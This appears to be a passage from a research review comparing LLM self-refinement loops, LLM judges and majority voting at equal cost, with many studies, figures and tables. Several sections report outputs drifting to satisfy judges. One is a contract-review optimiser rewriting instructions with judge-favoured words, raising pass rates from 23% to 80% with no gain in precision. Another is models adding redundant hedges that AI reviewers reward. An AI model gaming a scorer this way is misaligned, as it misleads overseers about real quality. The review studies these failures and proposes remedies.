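*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains that repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make a scorer's mistakes more common. The generator does not need to know about the judge's error or intend to deceive the judge. The error does have to differ between drafts, because overrating them all equally leaves their order unchanged.

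### Why the highest-scoring draft is often overrated

A judge can be right on average and still overrate the draft that the system releases. In this invented example, the judge's errors add up to zero:

| Draft | People's score | Judge's score | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Revision 1 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Revision 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Revision 3 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Revision 4 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

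The system releases revision 3, which the judge scored two points higher than the first draft. People see no improvement and would have preferred revision 1 or 2. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A draft can get the highest score by being good or by being overrated, so the highest score tends to be too high.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a model of this effect. Suppose the drafts' true quality has a standard deviation of s, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of e, and both follow bell curves and are independent. On average, the winner is better than a typical draft by

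κs² / √(s² + e²)

and the judge overrates it by

κe² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is about 1.03 for four drafts and 1.77 for 16. If s and e are both one point, the best-scoring of four drafts appears 1.46 points better than average and is really 0.73 points better. Selection still helps, but the scores exaggerate the benefit. If s is only 0.3, as it might be when later revisions barely differ, the apparent gain is about 1.1 points and the real gain less than 0.1.

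Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher on a set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The tasks had known answers, so the inflation came from selection on a small sample, not from an LLM judge's preferences.

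Averaging repeated judgments of each draft reduces random errors but not a consistent preference, such as a liking for generic reflection.

### Tests with newer models

Several 2026 studies found gaps between judges' scores and independent measures of quality, although none had people rate every round with the judge's rubric as Pan and colleagues did.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had recent models rewrite paragraphs from computer science papers. One prompt asked only for polishing. Another asked the model to address the concerns a peer reviewer was likely to raise. GPT-6 Astra responded to the second prompt by adding many qualifications, and two AI reviewers scored these versions an average of 1.22 points out of 10 higher than the polished ones. Four doctoral students who read 20 of the paragraphs reacted differently:

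| Human rating | Polished version | Version written for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (1–7, higher is worse) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The AI reviewers, by contrast, rated the rewrites as clearer. When another model deleted only the qualifications from rewrites by four models, the AI reviewers' overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points. Two annotators who checked 60 of the qualifications against the full papers agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. The AI reviewers' preference was therefore partly reasonable. The human readers did not rate scientific soundness.

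In these single rewrites, the models wrote for an imagined judge and received no scores. Liao and colleagues also ran three rounds in which a model reviewed and revised its own paragraph. The paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length, and the number of unsupported qualifications rose between the first and third rounds for all four models. After one round, three GPT models had retracted 11% to 25% of the original claims, and Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. No human readers rated these longer runs.

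*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman et al., 2026) tested a loop that used feedback from a separately run judge to revise patent applications written by GPT-5.6 Sol. At the model's fastest setting, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 by round 4. A control that revised without the judge's feedback reached 6.33, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on the feedback.

A patent attorney then scored 22 drafts an average of 1.85 points lower than the judge did. The correlation between their scores was 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects. The judge usually gave similar scores when it rescored a draft, so averaging more of its scores would not bring them closer to the attorney's.

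The attorney's lower scores do not prove reward hacking, because the judge might have been equally lenient from the start. A gap that widens as the loop continues would be evidence of it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this test during model training, comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. A fixed bias in either judge cannot create or hide a widening gap.

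*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a clearer case from a system for reviewing contracts. An optimiser rewrote the reviewing agent's instructions so that its explanations used words the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Because the optimiser revised a reusable prompt instead of one reply, the fault would affect every later answer.

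### Using a separate judge

Researchers have tested separate judges more than most other remedies, with mixed results. In the defensive-writing study, Claude and DeepSeek models reviewed GPT-6 Astra's writing and still rewarded the qualifications in it.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and choose one by its own judgment. Software tests measured how many of the chosen programs worked. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points with one candidate and by 59 points with 16, while true success rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger Qwen judge reduced the gap with 16 candidates to 38 points.

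Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem either. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts about maths answers and tested it with three judges from different model families, all of which had to approve an answer. The panel accepted 44% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% after.

A separate judge can still find different faults. Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. The study measured error detection, not score inflation.

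Using the same model may be less of a problem when software can verify the result. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted correct fixes to their own drafts and found little or no such bias.

### Hiding the history

The offline judge's results in the essay experiment suggest giving a judge only the current draft, and a later study supports hiding at least the earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 unchanged texts from 0 to 5, with and without a made-up failing score from an earlier round. Seven gave lower scores when they saw the failing score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points, and its share of passes fell by 22 percentage points.

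In the tests on one model and task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the effect. A refinement loop with this bias would reject good revisions, so anchoring to low scores cannot explain the inflation in the essay experiment. Still, both results are reasons to use a judge that does not see previous verdicts.

A fresh session alone may not make a judge better at finding errors. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% for error detection, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Reviews in the session that produced the work scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different. Reviewing a second time in that same session scored significantly lower, at 21.7%.

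### Making the judge answer first

The largest measured improvement came from changing the judge's task. Zhou required a judge to write its own answer to a maths problem before assessing the one it was given. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer.

This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. In the programming test, it reduced the larger judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but increased the small judge's gap from 59 to 64. It also requires an answer that can be checked for a match, but a customer service reply can be good in many ways. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work.

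### Gates, fresh tests and hidden criteria

Comparing versions before accepting a revision can prevent some damage. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model revising without a judge sometimes produced a fifth answer that was worse than its second. When a judge accepted only revisions it preferred, later answers almost always beat earlier ones. However, that system creates training data, and it still depends on the judge's preferences being right.

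Fresh test questions correct a different error, which is mistaking luck for improvement. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final versions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the exaggeration of gains on average, although single estimates were still off by about six points. If the same judge scores the fresh questions, however, it will still give higher scores to the kind of vocabulary it scored highly before.

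Leaving some criteria out of the generator's feedback could expose text written only to satisfy the criteria it was shown. RefineBench's partly guided runs did this, and models often failed to fix the faults that the feedback didn't mention. The experiment did not test whether hidden criteria reduce reward hacking, so they remain a proposed remedy for refinement loops.

### Fewer rounds and human checks

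Quality curves support limiting the number of rounds, and the right limit differs between models, as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of these studies tested a stopping rule based on human ratings.

Using periodic human checks to control a loop is also only a proposal. In the essay and patent experiments, human ratings revealed the gaps between judge and human scores but did not change what the loops did next. A developer could have people score the first and final versions of a sample of conversations without knowing which is which, then compare the average improvement in their scores with the average improvement in the judge's. If the difference between the two improvements had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across conversations, about 70 conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting that the judge overstated the improvement by an average of half a point.

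## Refinement against repeated sampling at equal cost

Even when a refined draft really is better than the first, the feedback may not be the reason. A loop of three rounds makes seven model calls, and a developer could use those calls for a simpler method.

### Why one answer is an unfair baseline

Most evaluations compare a refinement loop's output with a single answer. This gives the loop two advantages, feedback and much more compute, and extra compute can help even without feedback. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If it makes seven independent attempts and the system keeps the most frequent answer, the result is right at least 71% of the time, and more often if the wrong answers differ from each other.

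Majority voting needs no judge, rubric or revision prompt, so a fair test compares it with a refinement loop that uses the same number of tokens.

### Mirzaei's experiment

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran this test on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They answered 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). The experiment covered seven methods:

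- one chain of thought, meaning a single answer with written reasoning
- planning before solving
- Self-Refine with three rounds
- Reflexion, in which the model judges its own answer and retries if it thinks the answer is wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion that always retries three times
- best-of-eight, with the model choosing among its own answers
- a debate between three copies of the model

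The 7B model ran only four of these, which makes 36 comparisons in total.

For the baseline, Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question and calculated the accuracy of voting with 1 to 16 of them, which gave a curve of accuracy against tokens. Mirzaei compared each method with the point on the curve that used the same number of tokens, including the tokens the method used for criticism.

No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method did reliably worse than voting, by 3.6 to 14.1 percentage points, and in all ten the model was inspecting its own output. Only two of the ten remain significant after a stricter statistical correction across all 36 comparisons. The experiment could usually detect only differences of at least five or six points, so it does not rule out smaller benefits.

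The results for the 7B model on MATH-500 show how the comparison works:

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Voting at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 543 | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Self-Refine | 2,627 | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Forced Reflexion | 3,206 | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Best-of-eight, model chooses | 4,335 | 71.3% | 73.7% |

Self-Refine used nearly five times as many tokens as a single chain-of-thought answer and got the same share of questions right. The same number of tokens could have produced about five independent answers, and voting among them would have scored 6.3 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 11.1).

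Self-Refine was as accurate as a single chain of thought in five of the six model-benchmark combinations. Both methods ran without random sampling, so Self-Refine's first draft was probably the same as the single answer. Three rounds of criticism and revision therefore either left the answers unchanged or made as many correct answers wrong as they fixed.

Part of the gap comes from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call. An answer that reached the limit before its conclusion counted as wrong, which hurts a single revised answer more than a vote that needs only some of its answers to finish. On the 109 questions that every method answered, Self-Refine's deficit shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while best-of-eight went from 2.4 points behind voting to a significant lead of 2.7 points. These questions were the easier ones, so neither analysis is clearly right, but the one restricted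 to them weakens the claim that judging never beats voting.

### Choosing an answer or counting votes

To isolate the judge's contribution, Mirzaei also took the eight answers from each best-of-eight run and selected one by counting votes instead of letting the model choose. Both methods chose from the same answers, so only the selection could make a difference.

Counting was better by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the 1.5B model, 5.3 and 17.3 with the 3B model, and 2.0 and 1.3 with the 7B model. The differences with the 7B model were not statistically significant. The smallest model picked the first answer on the list about three quarters of the time, which suggests it was hardly comparing the answers.

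The larger model caught up mainly by agreeing with the vote more often. On MATH-500, the 7B model chose a different answer from the majority on only 24 of 150 questions. When exactly one of the two answers was correct, it was the model's in a third of cases. A judge has to be right in more than half of such cases to beat a vote.

These judges were small models assessing their own work with a one-line instruction. A stronger judge with a detailed rubric might do better. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, judges improved open-ended answers by selecting among several candidates.

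### Loops that never run

Reflexion was among the higher-scoring methods on the smallest model, with 74.0% on GSM8K, 3.9 points above voting at the same cost. That score involved no refinement, because the model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions across the two benchmarks and never retried.

This is a judge with t = 0 in the formula from the first section, so a round gains nothing however well the generator can revise. The forced version of Reflexion did run the loop, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 71.3%, 5.0 points below voting at the same cost.

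The 3B model behaved differently with the same code. It stopped immediately on 77% of GSM8K questions but only 31% of MATH-500 questions. Changing the model or task can therefore switch a loop on or off without an error message. Mirzaei recommends reporting how often an adaptive loop acts, which a developer could do by logging the share of drafts that the judge sends back.

Stronger models can have the same problem. *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) tested Self-Refine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that the critic accepted the first draft on most questions. Similarly, in the original Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT accepted most of its first drafts on school mathematics.

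Qin and colleagues also ran a version of the loop that told the critic to be sceptical and to reject the work until there were at least three drafts. On 100 very hard questions from HLE-Verified, a single answer scored 48%, the ordinary loop 53% and this version 58%. Forcing a capable model to revise can therefore help, although the new critic prompt could explain some of the gain.

The comparison with voting was mixed. On the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the forced loop got 169 right and voting with eight answers got 165. On the 388 visual puzzles in BabyVision, the loop solved 82 and voting solved 90. Qin and colleagues did not match the costs of the two methods.

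### Evidence in favour of sequential refinement

Some studies with stronger models found clear gains from sequential refinement.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on three reasoning benchmarks with equal token budgets. Having a model build on its earlier attempts beat voting among parallel attempts in 95.6% of configurations. This contradicts Mirzaei's results for Self-Refine, perhaps partly because the models and prompts were different.

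Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, had OpenAI's o3-mini solve problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. (This is a different Madaan from the lead author of Self-Refine.) They compared three methods with equal sequential budgets, meaning equal numbers of tokens on the path to the final answer:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One long chain of thought | 76.9% |
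| Sequential refinement of one answer | 81.5% |
| Several parallel drafts, a short summary of them, then refinement | 86.7% |

The parallel drafts make the third method use many more tokens in total. More importantly, the baseline was one long answer, so these results show that refinement can beat longer thinking, but not that it can beat voting.

In a related test, the researchers told o3-mini to explain the flaws in its solution before rewriting it. Compared with refining directly, this raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.1% on AIME 2024 and from 73.1% to 77.9% on AIME 2025. It made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Written feedback can therefore improve accuracy more than a bare request to try again, depending on the model.

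*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a more sceptical account of earlier sequential methods, including Self-Refine. It finds no demonstration that they produce better answers than parallel sampling without special training for the model. It reports that they often fail because the model keeps returning to the same answer instead of exploring others. An independent attempt cannot get stuck in this way because the model does not see its earlier answers.

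### Deciding when to revise

A refinement loop can save tokens by revising only when revision seems likely to help. *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno et al., 2026) describes CoRefine, which makes this decision without an LLM judge. A very small neural network uses the model's confidence in each token of its answer to determine whether to stop, recheck the reasoning or try a different approach.

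The network uses how confidence changes over the course of an answer. Wrong answers often started with slightly higher confidence than right ones but ended with lower confidence, so a simple rule based on early confidence would have been misleading.

CoRefine used an average of 2.7 attempts per problem. The table compares it with voting among 20 answers on four of the mathematics tests.

| Model and competition | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in tokens | Change in time |
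|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 0.0 | −77% | −43% |
| DeepSeek-8B, BRUMO 2025 | −4.6 | −78% | −19% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | +3.3 | −95% | +38% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | +3.4 | −62% | +35% |

Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Jin and colleagues also trained the network on answers to 30% of the problems from these competitions, and the results seem to cover all 30, including those used in training. The network's decisions may be less reliable on new problems.

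The savings also don't come from a comparison at equal token use. On AIME 2025, CoRefine with DeepSeek-8B used enough tokens for four or five votes instead of 20. The researchers did not test a vote of that size, which might have come close to the same accuracy.

Adaptive stopping can save money with parallel sampling too. In Qin and colleagues' system, a controlling model requests independent solutions one at a time and stops when it has enough evidence. On HLE-Verified, the system scored 56% at $1.59 per question, compared with 58% at $3.71 for always generating eight solutions and having the model combine them.

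### Tokens and waiting time

Two methods that use the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. Suppose the 7B model in Mirzaei's experiment generated 30 tokens a second. Self-Refine's 2,627 tokens on a MATH-500 question would take about 88 seconds because each call has to wait for the previous one. With enough hardware, the model could generate five independent answers at the same time and at full speed, and the slowest would finish within about 34 seconds because each answer is limited to 1,024 tokens.

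*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* measured the same trade-off with a stronger model. Sequential refinement reached 90.4% on AIME 2024 after 17 rounds and 442,000 sequential tokens. The method that started with parallel drafts reached 90.6% with the same total number of tokens, but only 172,000 of them were sequential. The user would wait for less than half as many tokens at about the same accuracy.

Saving tokens does not always save time. With Qwen3-32B, CoRefine used 95% fewer tokens than voting on AIME 2024 but took 38% longer. The 63% time saving in the paper's summary matches the best result of a different version, which starts with several parallel attempts. The sequential version reduced time by at most 43%.

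Mirzaei counted only the tokens that models wrote, which favours refinement because critics and revisers also read earlier drafts. This undercount is larger in conversations. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports that, in a pilot test of customer service agents, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. A judge that rereads such a conversation in every round could be expensive even if it writes only a few words.

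Compute can also be hard to measure. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched systems by requested thinking budget because a commercial service reported unreliable token counts. A developer can still compare methods directly by their cost in dollars.

### An equal-cost test with current models

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares refinement with repeated sampling at equal cost. Its benchmark, SELF-POT, counts every call toward the cost, including calls for criticism and selection. The table shows results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 mathematics problems, with one answer from the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

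| Method | Correct | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 of 60 | $0.051 |
| Flash, one critique and revision | 48 of 60 | $0.096 |
| Flash, two answers | 47 of 60 | $0.098 |
| Flash, majority vote of three | 50 of 60 | $0.144 |
| Flash, three answers and a model judge | 52 of 60 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 of 60 | $0.103 |

Revision solved one more problem than sampling two answers and voting, at almost the same price. This is a weak test of voting, because when two answers disagree there is no majority and the system keeps the first. Revision gained two problems, one by correcting a wrong answer and the other by replacing an empty output. With Qwen3-Next-80B, the only other model tested with revision, it turned one right answer into a wrong one and corrected none.

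The last row shows that a single answer from a stronger model solved nine more problems than a revised answer from Flash and cost less than a cent more. Flash's price falls by about half outside peak hours, which makes the choice between them less clear.

Revision made results much worse on 160 office-style tasks in which an agent worked with several apps. After every two steps, Flash reviewed its own progress and added advice to its working history. It completed 55 tasks, compared with 78 without the reviews, and the average cost rose from $0.020 to $0.030. These reviews resemble the turn-by-turn judging described earlier, except that the model judged its own work without a rubric.

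On the experiment's programming tasks, a judge chose among three programs but sometimes returned no usable choice, which left the system with nothing to submit. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the number of correct submissions from 376 to 437 out of 500, without any more model calls. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests, without using a judge, gave 453 correct submissions.

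*PACE* (2026) cites similar equal-budget comparisons for multi-agent debate. In one, Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 models from 11 vendor families and found that debate often tied with majority voting or did worse.

### Voting does not work for open conversation

Majority voting requires answers that software can compare. Software can count how many of five solutions to an equation end in 12, but it can't count matching replies to a customer in the same way, because five polite replies will all use different words. Mirzaei acknowledges that majority voting, the experiment's baseline, is unavailable for such tasks, and that refinement may well beat a weaker alternative such as picking a reply at random.

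Mathematics may also be an unfavourable test for refinement, because revising a numerical answer either changes the result or does not, while a conversational reply can improve in many small ways, such as adding a missing fact or a clearer next step. But the evidence on open-ended tasks is also mixed. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that only sufficiently large models gained reliably on open-ended tasks scored by LLM judges. In mathematics, most of the gain came from the first round of refinement.

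Researchers have developed substitutes for voting that work on open-ended text. *ModeX* (2026) selects one of several outputs without a judge. Its experiments include news summaries and compare the method with Self-Refine and an LLM judge. However, they compare four revisions with up to 16 separate outputs, so the budgets differ.

The closest equal-cost evidence from conversation is about teams of agents rather than refinement. Yang and Shi tested customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with a language model as the customer. They compared a single agent with a team made up of an agent that spoke to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation.

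The team's success rate averaged 28 points lower than the single agent's across the 12 combinations of model and company in the main analysis (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). When the researchers removed the limit in three combinations, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

A design fault in the agent team makes this result hard to generalise. The agent that gave orders could not see which database tools existed, and about three quarters of its orders to change data did not go through as written. Yang and Shi also designed a version with a checker that could veto messages and database changes, but they did not evaluate it. They cite Kang and colleagues (2026), who found that checkers improved airline agents' consistency over four attempts by 6 to 12 points, but that study did not match computing costs.

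None of these studies compares a judge-driven loop with repeated sampling at equal cost in open-ended conversation. Such a test could use the headphone example from the first section. The three-round loop that revises only the reply takes eight calls, which could instead cover one policy lookup, six independent replies and one judgment that picks the best. Because prompts differ in length, researchers would need to adjust the number of replies until the two versions cost the same.

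People would then compare the two final replies without knowing which method produced each. Both methods should use the same judge, so that the test measures the value of the judge's feedback rather than its ability to recognise a good reply. Sampling should only draft replies, without taking real actions such as issuing refunds, because the system could not easily undo the actions from drafts it discards.
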